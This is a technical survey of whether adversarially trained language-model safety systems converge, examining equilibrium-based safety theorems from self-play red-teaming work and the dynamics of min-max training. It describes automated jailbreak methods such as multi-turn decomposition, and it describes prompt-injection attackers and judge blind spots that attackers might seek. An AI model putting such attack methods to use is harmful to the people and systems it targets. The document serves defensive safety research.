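# Training stability of adversarially trained systems whose safety depends on convergence

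## Adversarial training as a game, and what it means for it to converge

Adversarial training is a family of machine-learning methods that train a model against an opponent with an opposing objective. The opponent may be another neural network, or a search procedure that looks for the input on which the model does worst. Developers use it when ordinary training data would miss the cases that matter most, for instance because attackers will look for those cases after release. The theory behind it comes from the study of games, and its guarantees usually describe an equilibrium, a point where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, but training two opposed networks does not always lead to such a point.

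Take a language model that should refuse harmful requests, and a second model that learns to write prompts that get harmful answers out of it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, built a system of this kind and named it Self-RedTeam. In each round the attacker receives a seed request, harmful or harmless, and rewrites it. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it, and a separate classifier judges the exchange. Reinforcement learning then shifts each side towards whatever earned it reward. (In Self-RedTeam a single network plays both parts under different instructions. The game still has two players, and it is easier to picture two models.)

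### Players, strategies and payoff

A strategy in this game is a complete policy. The attacker's strategy A is a probability distribution over prompts. The defender's strategy D gives a distribution over answers for every possible prompt, including prompts nobody has sent yet. The payoff runs from −1 to 1: an unsafe answer scores −1, a plain refusal scores 0, and an answer that is both safe and useful scores more than 0. Write V(A, D) for the average payoff when A meets D. The defender tries to raise V and the attacker tries to lower it, which gives the minimax objective

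min over A of max over D of V(A, D).

The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. The reward that Liu and colleagues use in training also includes terms for correct formatting and faithful rewriting of the seed, which are not part of this payoff.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. The attacker's best response to a fixed defender is any strategy that minimises V, such as always sending the single most damaging prompt. The defender's best response to a fixed attacker is to give the best available answer to each prompt the attacker sends. Its behaviour on all other prompts does not affect its payoff, so an attacker that sends only a narrow range of prompts leaves most of the defender's policy unconstrained.

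The pair (A, D) is a Nash equilibrium when each strategy is a best response to the other. For every alternative A′ and D′,

V(A, D′) ≤ V(A, D) ≤ V(A′, D).

The payoff at that point is the value of the game, v. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. Equilibria are attractive for safety work because, as *Easy as ABCs* (2024) states for all two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy secures the value of the game even against an opponent that responds to it perfectly. A defender with that property would be robust to attackers that were not in its training, and from this Liu and colleagues derive a theorem that the equilibrium defender answers every prompt safely.

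### How far a policy is from equilibrium

Exploitability measures how far a worst-case opponent can push a fixed policy below the value of the game. For the defender it is

exploitability(D) = v − min over A′ of V(A′, D).

The attacker has a matching shortfall, the amount by which the best possible defender could hold V above v. Adding the two makes v cancel and leaves the duality gap:

gap(A, D) = max over D′ of V(A, D′) − min over A′ of V(A′, D).

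The same number is the sum of what each player would gain by switching to a best response. It is zero exactly when the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, and if it is at most ε, the pair is an ε-equilibrium.

Suppose, for example, that v is 0, which holds if the attacker can always send a request whose best answer is a plain refusal. The defender refuses everything its training attacker sends, so the payoff during training is 0. But it answers one unfamiliar style of prompt unsafely 30% of the time and refuses otherwise. Its worst case is −0.3 and its exploitability is 0.3, though no one could tell this from the training record. Suppose also that some of the training attacker's prompts are harmless questions, and that answering them usefully would have raised the payoff to 0.2. The duality gap is then 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5.

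Research on game-playing programs often calls the summed quantity NashConv. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses "exploitability" for the sum, while *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software framework for research on games, uses it for the sum divided by the number of players. In a two-player game, published exploitability figures for the same policy can therefore differ by a factor of two.

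Results against a single opponent are a poor substitute for any of these measures. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker, with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent lost by 0.72 per game against a player built with CFR+, an algorithm that approaches equilibrium. Its NashConv was 4.78 over the two seats (2.39 per seat), slightly worse than the 4.74 of a player that picks its moves at random. The CFR+ player played soundly but did not look for the agent's particular weaknesses.

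Exploitability measures how badly a system does in the worst case, but not how hard that worst case is to find. Timbers and colleagues illustrate this with chess, where a strong program that loses to one very clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Similarly, a single prompt that reliably draws an unsafe answer from a chatbot takes its worst case to −1, the same value as for a model that never refuses anything. Computing exploitability exactly also requires an exact best response, which is out of reach for language models, so evaluators have to estimate it.

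### Which equilibrium, and which weights

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, knowing that the follower will choose the best response to it. In the objective above, the attacker is the leader. Deployment reverses the order, because the developer freezes the defender and attackers can then study it for as long as they like. The developer therefore cares about max over D of min over A of V(A, D), which is less than or equal to the min-max value. If both players can randomise freely over a finite set of strategies, the two values are equal by the minimax theorem, and the order doesn't matter.

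The theorem's conditions generally fail when the players' choices are network weights, as they are in training. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives a small example in which one player chooses x to minimise sin(x + y) and the other chooses y to maximise it. If the minimising player goes first, the other can always choose y so that sin(x + y) = 1, so a Stackelberg equilibrium exists, with payoff 1. There is no Nash equilibrium in fixed choices of x and y, because the minimising player can lower any payoff above −1 and the maximising player can raise any payoff below 1.

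In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) treat red-teaming as a game in which an attacker model moves first and a separate defender model responds. They seek a defender that gives its best response to every possible prompt, even those the attacker would not send, and an attacker that anticipates those responses when choosing its prompts. They call the exact solution generally intractable for large language models and approximate it by training one model at a time while holding the other fixed.

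All these definitions are global, meaning they compare a strategy with every alternative, but gradient methods only explore nearby ones. At a local equilibrium, no small change helps either player, though a large one might. For example, a quite different style of attack could succeed even though slightly adjusting the attacker's weights would not help it.

Local solutions also depend on the order of play. Jin and colleagues use f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y², again with x minimising. If y is fixed at zero, moving x away from the origin in either direction lowers the payoff, so the origin is not a local Nash equilibrium. If y instead responds to x with its best choice, 5x/2, the payoff becomes 21x²/4, which is lowest at the origin. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) found in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* that ordinary gradient training of image generators can settle at points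 of this type, and that the networks performed well there. Settling at a point that is not a Nash equilibrium is therefore not a failure in itself, but guarantees proved for Nash equilibria do not apply there.

Convergence can also refer to either the last iterate or the average iterate. The last iterate is the final set of weights. The average iterate is a player that picks one of the policies saved during the run at random and plays it. Suppose a defender can block only one of two styles of attack at a time, and scores 0 for a block and −1 for a miss. If the defender keeps switching to whichever style is current, every snapshot of it has a worst case of −1. The average over the run blocks each style half the time, so its worst case is −0.5, which is the value of the game. Its exploitability is therefore 0, compared with 0.5 for each snapshot. Many convergence theorems for zero-sum games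 are about the average iterate, but developers normally ship the last one.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, keep a running average of each model's weights and use it to generate training examples. Averaging the weights of several networks does not generally produce a network that behaves like a random choice among them.

### Smooth training, convergence and safety

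Reports on adversarial training often confuse smoothness, convergence and safety. Training is smooth when losses and win rates change slowly and without spikes. Convergence is a property of the two strategies, and safety depends on what the model does when people use it.

Training curves can flatten for reasons unrelated to equilibrium. Each update moves the weights by roughly the learning rate times the gradient, so lowering the learning rate flattens the curves wherever the weights are. Liu and colleagues scheduled the learning rate to fall from 5 × 10⁻⁷ towards 5 × 10⁻⁸ over 300 steps and stopped at step 200, when the schedule would have cut it to about a third of its starting value. By then, the defender's rate of harmless answers had levelled off near 100%. They take this as a sign that training was heading for the safe region, but they also state that their theorem describes an equilibrium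 and does not guarantee that training reaches one.

In their own tests, however, an automated multi-turn attack called X-Teaming still succeeded against the three trained Qwen2.5 models 62%, 80% and 66% of the time, down from 88%, 88% and 76%. Part of that may have little to do with convergence, since the formal game covers only single prompts. But PAIR, which refines a single prompt and so is covered by the game, also succeeded between 10.8% and 18.5% of the time. At an exact equilibrium, PAIR should have found no successful attacks, unless the classifier that scored the test and the one that supplied the training reward differ in what they classify as harmful. More likely, the defender had learned to beat its training attacker but was still some way from equilibrium.

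OpenAI's GPT-Red, an attacker trained to plant malicious instructions in material that other models read, raises the same issue at a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls the training "healthy and stable", citing an attack success rate that dips whenever the defender patches one strategy and recovers when the attacker finds another. This is useful training for both models, but it shows that both are still changing in response to each other. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on GPT-Red's attacks, held attack success below 4% in one held-out exercise, and the paper says robustness "remains far from solved".

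A training curve can also look good because the opponent has stopped exploring. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that reinforcement learning can raise an attacker's success while narrowing its range of attacks. By the twelfth iteration, an attacker facing a frozen defender scored 0.496 on a measure of retained diversity, compared with 0.891 for one whose defender was also learning.

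Reaching an equilibrium solves only the game that the designers specified. If every request in the game is harmful and the payoff penalises only harm, refusing everything is an equilibrium strategy. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues include harmless requests and penalise refusals of them. They also report that LLM-LAT, which trains a model against disturbances to its internal activations, nearly eliminated harmful answers in Llama-3.1-8B but cut its compliance with harmless requests on one test from 92.4% to 0.4%. A program that refuses everything is harmless before any training, so harmlessness does not require convergence.

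A faulty classifier has worse consequences. If it scores some kind of harmful answer as safe and useful, the equilibrium defender will give that answer, because a best response maximises the classifier's score. The attacker's payoff can also be faulty. Paulus and colleagues argue that negating the defender's reward makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker can win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. They instead reward the attacker for getting harmful requests answered and harmless ones refused, which makes the game non-zero-sum. They also think the zero-sum version would not come close to its equilibrium in practice.

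### The same game in other systems

Image classifiers train against an opponent that alters the input, usually too slightly for a person to notice. The goal is for the label to stay correct for every alteration within a set limit. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, and the goal is output that covers the full variety of the real data. A related method trains an internal representation against a discriminator that learns to predict a protected attribute from it, such as a person's sex.

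Reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error, may face an adversarial agent that steers them towards failure, or a penalty that grows whenever they break a safety constraint. The developer wants the agent to stay within limits under the worst conditions the opponent can create. For language models, the opponent is an attacking model, and the defender is trained to refuse harmful requests and ignore malicious instructions hidden in the web pages and emails it reads. In debate, models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who may know less than they do, in the hope that honest argument is the winning strategy.

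## How to find out whether a safety claim depends on convergence

Safety claims about adversarially trained systems often combine facts about the finished model with assumptions about how training went. A reader can separate them by writing the claim as one sentence about the model people will use, listing everything that must be true for that sentence to follow, and marking the items that concern training. The sentence should state which inputs it covers, what counts as unsafe, and whether it holds for every answer or only on average.

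People can easily drop conditions about training when they repeat a result. Jaques (2025), in the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, said of Self-RedTeam, which she co-wrote, that "if the game converges to the Nash, the defender is fully safe" against any prompt the adversary can find. According to the summary on the talk's web page, which gives no condition, the defender "gains theoretical guarantees to handle any adversarial prompt safely".

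As a sentence about the deployed model, the claim is that the released model answers every prompt safely. The argument from game theory needs all of the following:

- The payoff is −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one, and a refusal scores 0.
- The judge, the model that assigns the payoff, recognises unsafe answers correctly.
- The attacker in the game could have sent any prompt that real users can send.
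- Each player's training reward is this payoff and nothing else.
- Training reached a Nash equilibrium.
- The released model behaves as the defender did at that equilibrium.

The last two items concern how training turned out. Developers can examine the others by reading the reward code, testing the judge and comparing the game with the intended use. The final item can fail even after successful training if only the average iterate reached equilibrium and the developer ships the last one, or if the developer changes how the model produces its answers. Liu and colleagues sampled answers at random during training, but in their safety tests the model always gave its most likely continuation.

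A quick check is to imagine receiving the same weights with no record of their training. If the evidence for the claim would be just as strong, the claim does not depend on convergence.

### Three kinds of claim

In an equilibrium claim, the model is safe because neither player could do better by changing its strategy. The Self-RedTeam theorem and the usual safety argument for debate are examples.

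An opponent claim requires only that the training attacker was strong enough. Suppose a developer freezes the defender D and measures its average payoff V(A, D) against the attacker A. If no other attacker could lower that payoff by more than δ, D's worst-case average payoff is at least V(A, D) − δ. This holds even if D is not a best response to any attacker and the players cycled throughout training. Claims about image classifiers trained on altered inputs usually take this form, with a search for the most damaging alteration in place of A. Justifying δ is hard because an attacker can stop improving even when stronger attacks exist.

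A finished-model claim is based on tests or proofs about the frozen weights, such as a measured attack success rate or a proof that no input change within a set limit alters a classifier's label. Convergence might explain why the result is good, but the result holds whether or not training converged.

A paper can make more than one kind of claim. Liu and colleagues report benchmark results, which are finished-model claims, alongside their theorem. These results would be just as valid if training had never approached an equilibrium, and good scores do not show that it reached one.

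### The Self-RedTeam theorem

The theorem states that if (A\*, D\*) is a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every prompt has a payoff of at least 0 and is therefore safe. Liu and colleagues prove it by contradiction:

1. Suppose that D\* answers some prompt x unsafely, for a payoff of −1.
2. An attacker that always sends x would hold the average payoff to −1. Since A\* is a best response, it does at least as well, so V(A\*, D\*) ≤ −1.
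3. Now replace D\* with a defender that refuses everything. Refusals score 0, so the payoff against A\* rises to 0.
4. The defender has gained by switching, so D\* was not a best response to A\*, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

Step 2 extends the guarantee to prompts that the attacker never sends. If the attacker has not yet discovered x, the average payoff can be 0 while x still works, so there is no contradiction. Step 3 depends on the score assumed for a refusal. Liu and colleagues defend that assumption by arguing that most reward models rate helpfulness as well as harm, so a bare refusal counts as safe but unhelpful. If a refusal scored −0.5, the same steps would guarantee only an average of −0.5 on each prompt.

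Liu and colleagues say in an appendix on the theorem's scope that they do not promise convergence. There they also treat the extra reward terms for formatting and faithful rewriting as rules that limit the strategies each player may use. Under these rules, the attacker must remain able to produce harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse them. Liu and colleagues conclude that the theorem applies unchanged to this constrained game.

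The proof has a small gap, because both of its substitutions break the rules. An attacker that always sends one harmful prompt produces no harmless ones, and a defender that refuses everything also refuses harmless questions. The proof still works if each player changes its behaviour only on harmful prompts, or only on harmless ones, but it must then also assume that every prompt has a safe answer that the rules allow.

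### What an approximate equilibrium guarantees

No real training run reaches an exact equilibrium, so it matters how quickly the guarantee weakens away from one. The following derivation, which is not in Liu and colleagues' paper, extends the proof to an ε-equilibrium (A, D). Let V(x, D) be the average payoff when the attacker always sends prompt x.

The attacker cannot gain more than ε by always sending x, so V(x, D) ≥ V(A, D) − ε.

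The defender cannot gain more than ε by refusing everything, which scores 0, so V(A, D) ≥ −ε.

Therefore V(x, D) ≥ −2ε for every prompt x.

This is a bound on an average, and a good average can hide unsafe answers. Let p be the chance that the defender answers x unsafely, and let r be the average payoff of its safe answers to x. Then (1 − p)r − p ≥ −2ε, which rearranges to

p ≤ (r + 2ε)/(1 + r).

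If ε is 0.01 and the defender's only safe answer to x is a plain refusal, r is 0 and at most 2% of its answers can be unsafe. If its safe answers instead earn the top score of 1, the limit rises to 51%, because each one offsets an unsafe answer. Better convergence would barely lower this limit, which is still 50% when ε is 0.

The problem comes from randomness in the defender's answers. A defender that always gives the same answer to the same prompt scores either −1 or at least 0 on it, so a bound of −2ε rules out unsafe answers if ε is below 0.5. However, ε must then be the value for that deterministic defender, not for the randomly sampling model used in training.

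Another version of the bound leaves out the attacker's progress. Refusing everything guarantees the defender 0, so the value of the game is at least 0, and V(x, D) can never fall below minus the defender's exploitability. This turns a claim about equilibrium into a claim about the finished model. An evaluator who could establish that a frozen defender's exploitability is at most 0.02 would get the same limits of 2% and 51% without knowing anything about the training run.

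### Safety for each response

MAGIC (Wen et al.) objects that the Self-RedTeam theorem guarantees safety only in expectation. For its own sequential game, it seeks a stricter solution called a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives its best response to every possible prompt and the attacker plans for those responses. An ordinary Nash equilibrium requires the defender to do well only on average over the prompts the attacker sends.

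Suppose the attacker can send one of two prompts. The best answer to the first is a refusal, worth 0. The second is a question about household chemicals, with a safe and useful answer worth 1. The attacker always sends the first prompt, and the defender always refuses it. If sent the second, the defender would give the useful answer half the time and a dangerous one, worth -1, the other half, for an average of 0. The attacker gains nothing by switching to the second prompt, and the defender cannot score above 0 on the first, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It satisfies the Self-RedTeam theorem when "safe" refers to the average payoff, even though half the answers to the second prompt are dangerous. It is not subgame-perfect, because the defender could do better on the second prompt by always giving the useful answer.

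The theorem in MAGIC assumes that every prompt has a refusal or other safe fallback with a payoff of at least 0. For each prompt, the defender could always give an answer with the highest payoff, so its average payoff must equal that highest payoff. Giving any worse answer with positive probability would lower the average, so every answer the defender ever gives to the prompt must earn the highest payoff, which is at least 0 because of the fallback. MAGIC defines a safe answer as one with a payoff of at least 0, so every answer the defender gives is safe.

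This guarantee also weakens less when the solution is only approximate. If the defender's average payoff on a prompt is within ε of the best possible, the derivation above gives p ≤ ε/(1 + r) instead. The table shows the largest share of unsafe answers that each condition allows on a single prompt.

| Average payoff of safe answers (r) | Exact Nash equilibrium | ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.01 | Within 0.01 of the best payoff on every prompt |
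|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 35% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 50% | 51% | 0.5% |

The theorem requires a much stronger premise, that the defender already gives the best available answer to every prompt. If a refusal is better than any unsafe answer, safety then follows almost immediately, and the proof never uses the attacker's half of the equilibrium. The theorem does not show why training would produce such a defender.

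Training improves the defender on the prompts it receives. If a prompt makes up a share q of the attacker's output, a defender within ε of its best average payoff can answer that prompt unsafely with probability up to ε/(q(1 + r)). With ε = 0.01 and r = 0, the defender can answer a prompt unsafely every time if the attacker sends it 1% of the time or less.

Paulus and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In their game, both players are penalised for drifting from a reference model, and if each policy is a table with a separate entry for every prompt, there is exactly one equilibrium. The defender's best entry for a given prompt does not depend on the attacker in this idealised game, but in practice the attacker determines which prompts training covers.

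*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a successor to MAGIC, adopts the same theorem but says that deep reinforcement learning pushes the two models into local optima away from the equilibrium. The attacker settles on a few kinds of attack that earn high reward, and the defender loses its resistance to earlier ones. DACE therefore rewards varied attacks and replays old ones. This may help the defender resist more kinds of attack, but it does not establish a best response to every prompt.

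### Testing the remaining premises

Both theorems concern what the judge scores as safe. Liu and colleagues offer evidence that their results are not an artefact of their judge, WildGuard. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, did better on 8 of 11 measures than one trained with WildGuard, even though WildGuard supplied the evaluation scores. Separate judges scored the automated attacks, and results also improved on benchmarks with predefined labels. This is good evidence that the average gains are real, but it is not enough for the theorems, because a judge that is right on almost all benchmark prompts can still have a blind spot, and a best-responding attacker would look for it.

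Paulus and colleagues argue that judges are unreliable at giving absolute scores and better at choosing between two answers, so they train on comparisons. Comparisons have no natural zero, so "a payoff of at least 0" no longer defines safety. The prompt-by-prompt argument still works if the judge always prefers some available safe answer to every unsafe one. An evaluator can test this by pairing refusals with unsafe answers and checking which the judge picks.

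The next thing to check is which attacks the game allows. In the constrained game, the defender is safe only against attacks that satisfy the constraints. Paulus and colleagues use a penalty that keeps attacks close to readable text, and they say they focus on natural-language attacks and leave the rest to filters that detect improbable strings. X-Teaming, the multi-turn attack in Liu and colleagues' tests, breaks a harmful request into innocent-looking questions spread over several turns. A judge that looks at one exchange at a time could rate every answer as safe, so even an exact equilibrium of the single-prompt game would not rule the attack out.

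The reward used in training may also differ from the payoff in the theorem, and this can tighten the limit on unsafe answers. Liu and colleagues give the defender the same top reward for refusing a harmful prompt as for answering a harmless one safely. If that top reward is scaled to 1, a defender that handles both correctly earns 1 on every prompt, so at an ε-equilibrium the average reward on each prompt is at least 1 − 2ε. An unsafe answer to a harmful prompt scores −1, so the share of such answers is at most ε, or 1% when ε is 0.01. The 51% figure therefore applies to the idealised payoff in the theorem, where a refusal earns less than a useful answer. For prompts that the judge considers harmless, the limit depends on how heavily the reward weighs harm against refusal, and is 2ε if the two weights are equal.

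Bonuses for the attacker weaken the Self-RedTeam argument. If these bonuses can vary by up to w, the attacker may avoid sending a damaging prompt to keep a bonus, and the bound on each prompt weakens from −2ε to −(2ε + w). DACE gives the attacker a bonus of up to 1 for a successful attack in a neglected category and nothing for one that makes its collection of attacks less varied. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the game is then no longer zero-sum. If payoffs range from −1 to 1, a bonus that large would put the bound at or below the lowest possible payoff, so it would guarantee nothing. The MAGIC theorem is unaffected because its proof uses only the defender's payoff.

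Penalties for drifting from the starting model also change the game, because the ideal defender then keeps a small probability of giving any answer the starting model might have given. The effect is tiny at the coefficient Liu and colleagues used, 0.01. If an unsafe answer scores 1 less than a refusal, the ideal defender's odds of choosing it over the refusal are the starting model's odds multiplied by e⁻¹⁰⁰.

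The definition of a Nash equilibrium assumes that each player can change its strategy while the other's stays fixed. But Self-RedTeam uses the same weights for both roles, so an update that improves the attacker also changes the defender. Paulus and colleagues object that a model able to write harmful attacks under the right instructions is bound to be unsafe as a defender, so they train two separate models. Evaluators of a system with shared weights should therefore also test it with the attacker's instructions.

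## Why training two opposed players can cycle, diverge or settle in the wrong place

The theorems for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC assume that the players have already reached an equilibrium, but gradient training has to get them there. When a developer trains a single network, each small enough step lowers the loss, so the loss measures progress. Two opposed players generally have no such measure, because a step that helps one hurts the other. They can keep updating forever without getting closer to an equilibrium, even in a game with only two parameters.

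### The game f(x, y) = xy

Suppose the model has a single weight x and its opponent a single weight y. The model changes x to lower the loss f(x, y) = xy, and the opponent changes y to raise it. The only equilibrium is (0, 0), because whenever one player's weight is nonzero, the other player can do better by changing its own.

The gradient is y for the model and x for the opponent. If both players step at the same time with learning rate η, the updates are

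x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx.

After one step, the squared distance from equilibrium is (x − ηy)² + (y + ηx)². The cross terms cancel, leaving (1 + η²)(x² + y²), so every step multiplies the distance by √(1 + η²). With η = 0.1, the distance grows by about half a percent per step and is 1.64 times its starting value after 100 steps. A smaller learning rate slows this outward spiral but never reverses it.

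In alternating training, the model updates x first, and the opponent then updates y using the new x. This keeps x² − ηxy + y² constant, so (x, y) moves around an ellipse.

The extragradient method takes a trial step, measures the gradients there, and applies them from the original point:

x ← x − η(y + ηx) and y ← y + η(x − ηy).

Each update multiplies the distance by √(1 − η² + η⁴), which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. The table shows all three methods from the same starting point, with η = 0.1.

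| Step | Simultaneous (x, y) | Alternating (x, y) | Extragradient (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0.1) | (1, 0.1) | (0.99, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0.99, 0.2) | (0.99, 0.199) | (0.970, 0.198) |
| 3 | (0.97, 0.299) | (0.970, 0.296) | (0.941, 0.293) |
| Distance after 100 steps | 1.64 | 1.02 | 0.61 |

The first few steps are nearly identical, although one method diverges, one cycles and one converges.

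When the players update alternately, they never settle, but the running average of their positions converges to the equilibrium at zero. Each update adds η times the current x to y, so the x values sum to the total change in y divided by η. Since y stays bounded, the average of x over T steps shrinks in proportion to 1/(ηT), and the same argument applies to y. Both averages are within about 0.2 of zero after 100 steps and about 0.02 after 1,000. Averaging does not make simultaneous training converge at a fixed learning rate. After 1,000 simultaneous steps, the last point is about 145 from equilibrium and the average is about 1.45 from it.

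Terms like xy are common in adversarial training. Such a term appears whenever a penalty multiplier rises in response to a broken safety constraint. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) shows the same circling in a GAN with one weight per player.

### A test for the learning rate

Most games also have some curvature that pulls the players inwards. Whether the pull is strong enough depends on the joint update direction, v = (−∂f/∂x, ∂f/∂y), and on its Jacobian J, the matrix that describes how v changes when the weights move slightly. Near an equilibrium, a simultaneous step multiplies a small deviation by I + ηJ, where I is the identity matrix. If λ is an eigenvalue of J, the matching part of the deviation is multiplied by 1 + ηλ, and it shrinks when

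|1 + ηλ|² = 1 + 2η Re(λ) + η²|λ|² < 1.

This requires Re(λ) to be negative and η < −2Re(λ)/|λ|² for every eigenvalue λ, so the eigenvalue with the lowest limit sets the upper bound on the learning rate.

The real part of λ measures the inward pull and the imaginary part measures the speed of rotation. For f = xy, the eigenvalues are ±i, so the limit on the learning rate is zero and no learning rate works. Adding a little curvature gives f = 0.05x² + xy − 0.05y², which has eigenvalues −0.1 ± i and a limit of 0.2/1.01, or about 0.2. Without the rotation, the eigenvalue would be −0.1 and the limit would be 20.

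Rotation forces small steps because a gradient step is straight, and a straight step along the edge of a circle ends outside it. The outward error in the squared distance grows with η² and the inward pull with η, so the distance shrinks only if η is small, which makes progress slow. The best learning rate in this example is about 0.1, and halving the distance takes about 140 steps. If the curvature were ten times weaker, with eigenvalues −0.01 ± i, the best rate would be ten times smaller and halving the distance would take nearly 14,000 steps. Mescheder and colleagues note that eigenvalues close to the imaginary axis, which earlier work had observed in real GANs, can make the required learning rate intractably small.

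### Extragradient steps, optimism and noise

The extragradient method works on xy because the gradients at the trial point are slightly rotated towards the equilibrium. It computes two gradients per update, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. Optimistic updates approximate it with one new gradient per update, by moving 2η times the current direction minus η times the previous one, so they only need to store an old gradient. On xy with η = 0.1, they also shrink the distance to the equilibrium by about half a percent per step. With exact gradients, both methods converge in the last iterate in this game, so the developer can ship the final weights.

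Real training estimates gradients from samples, and the noise can undo the benefit of extragradient. Suppose each gradient on xy has an independent random error with mean square σ². An extragradient update removes a fraction of about η² of the squared distance from equilibrium, while the error adds about η²σ². These effects balance when the squared distance is about σ², so the players stay about σ from equilibrium however small the learning rate is. If the game has curvature of 0.1, the fraction removed is proportional to η rather than η², and the squared distance settles at about 5ησ², which a smaller learning rate does reduce.

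*Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2026) partly solves this problem by proving that perturbed versions of both methods have last-iterate convergence despite noise. If the number of steps T is known in advance, the bound on the duality gap shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. A second bound, for general closed convex sets, shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as many. The results apply only to convex-concave games, in which the loss is bowl-shaped in the model's weights and dome-shaped in the opponent's. Neural networks do not generally satisfy this condition.

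### Making the opponent faster

Unequal learning rates help in some games and do nothing in others. In the earlier example f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y², the origin is a Stackelberg equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. With equal learning rates, the eigenvalues there are ±i√21, so simultaneous training spirals away. If the opponent's rate is τ times the model's, the eigenvalues add up to 2 − 2τ and multiply to 21τ, so their real parts are negative whenever τ is above 1. With rates of 0.05 for the model and 0.2 for the opponent, deviations eventually shrink by about 5% per step. If the model is the faster player, training moves away from the origin at any learning rate.

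Jin and colleagues proved a general version of this for an idealised limit. In that limit, apart from degenerate cases, the stable points of gradient training are exactly the local solutions of the game in which the model commits first. The model also commits first at deployment, but these solutions are only local.

Fiez and colleagues instead change the model's gradient to account for how the opponent will respond. In zero-sum games, the only stable points of their method are local Stackelberg equilibria. In their GAN experiments, it removed cycling even at learning rates that can make ordinary simultaneous training cycle. The drawback is that the update uses second derivatives of the opponent's objective. They also prove convergence for a version in which the opponent takes ordinary gradient steps, provided that training starts from a good enough point and the model's learning rate becomes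 vanishingly small relative to the opponent's.

Unequal learning rates do not help when the opponent has no curvature of its own. On xy, they leave the eigenvalues purely imaginary, at ±i√τ, and Mescheder and colleagues found that they did not help their one-weight GAN either.

Developers can also let the opponent take k steps for each step of the model, which multiplies the compute needed to train the opponent by about k. On xy, training then follows another closed orbit if η√k is below 2 and diverges if it is above 2, so a moderate number of extra steps does not make it converge.

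Training behaves differently if the opponent plays its full best response before each model step. If y must stay between −1 and 1, the best response is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative, so each model step moves x towards zero by η. Once x is within η of zero, it stays there, and the model's worst-case loss is at most η, even though y keeps jumping between −1 and 1 and never converges. Adversarial training of image classifiers approximates this best response by searching for a damaging input before each update.

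*Robust No-Regret Learning in Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald, 2022) gives convergence rates for convex-concave games. If the opponent responds perfectly, the average of the model's strategies comes within ε of a Stackelberg strategy after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². If the opponent approximates its response with gradient steps, the bound becomes 1/ε³, so making the result ten times more accurate takes 1,000 times as many steps instead of 100. Neither bound covers the last iterate.

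### Regularisation and averaging

Regularisation adds a penalty that supplies the missing curvature. In the earlier example, adding 0.05x² − 0.05y² to xy moved the eigenvalues from ±i to −0.1 ± i. The equilibrium stayed in place only because the penalty was centred on it. In the game (x − 1)(y − 1), which has its equilibrium at (1, 1), the same penalty moves the solution to about (1.09, 0.89). A weaker penalty moves it less but requires smaller steps. Many language-model games penalise drift from a reference model, which involves the same trade-off.

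The choice of penalty also affects whether training converges. Mescheder and colleagues proved local convergence for GANs trained with a penalty that pushes the discriminator's gradient towards zero. Training with another popular penalty, which pushes the gradient towards a fixed non-zero size, failed to converge on their one-weight example.

Averaging has the broadest guarantee, which is based on regret, the difference between a player's average result over the run and the result of the best single strategy in hindsight. When the two players' regrets are added, the payoffs they received cancel, leaving the duality gap of their average strategies. If both regrets shrink to zero, these average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, even if the players cycle forever.

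This argument holds even if the game is not convex-concave, but it requires small regrets, which gradient methods guarantee only when each player's own problem is convex. To get the guarantee, a developer must also keep the saved policies and choose among them at random when the system is used. Averaging their weights into one network gives the same guarantee only in convex-concave games.

Some training code instead blends each new set of weights with the previous set and continues from the result. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) point out in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* that this is the same as lowering the learning rate. If the new set makes up a fraction α of the blend, the effective learning rate is α times the original.

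### Cycles in games that are not convex-concave

When a game is not convex-concave, passing the local test does not guarantee convergence from a distant start. *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics* (Mourrat, 2026) shows that a weaker condition, which many researchers had hoped would be enough, does not guarantee convergence either. Under this condition, each player's possible gain from a best response is at most a constant times the square of its gradient. In ordinary minimisation, the corresponding condition ensures fast convergence from any starting point.

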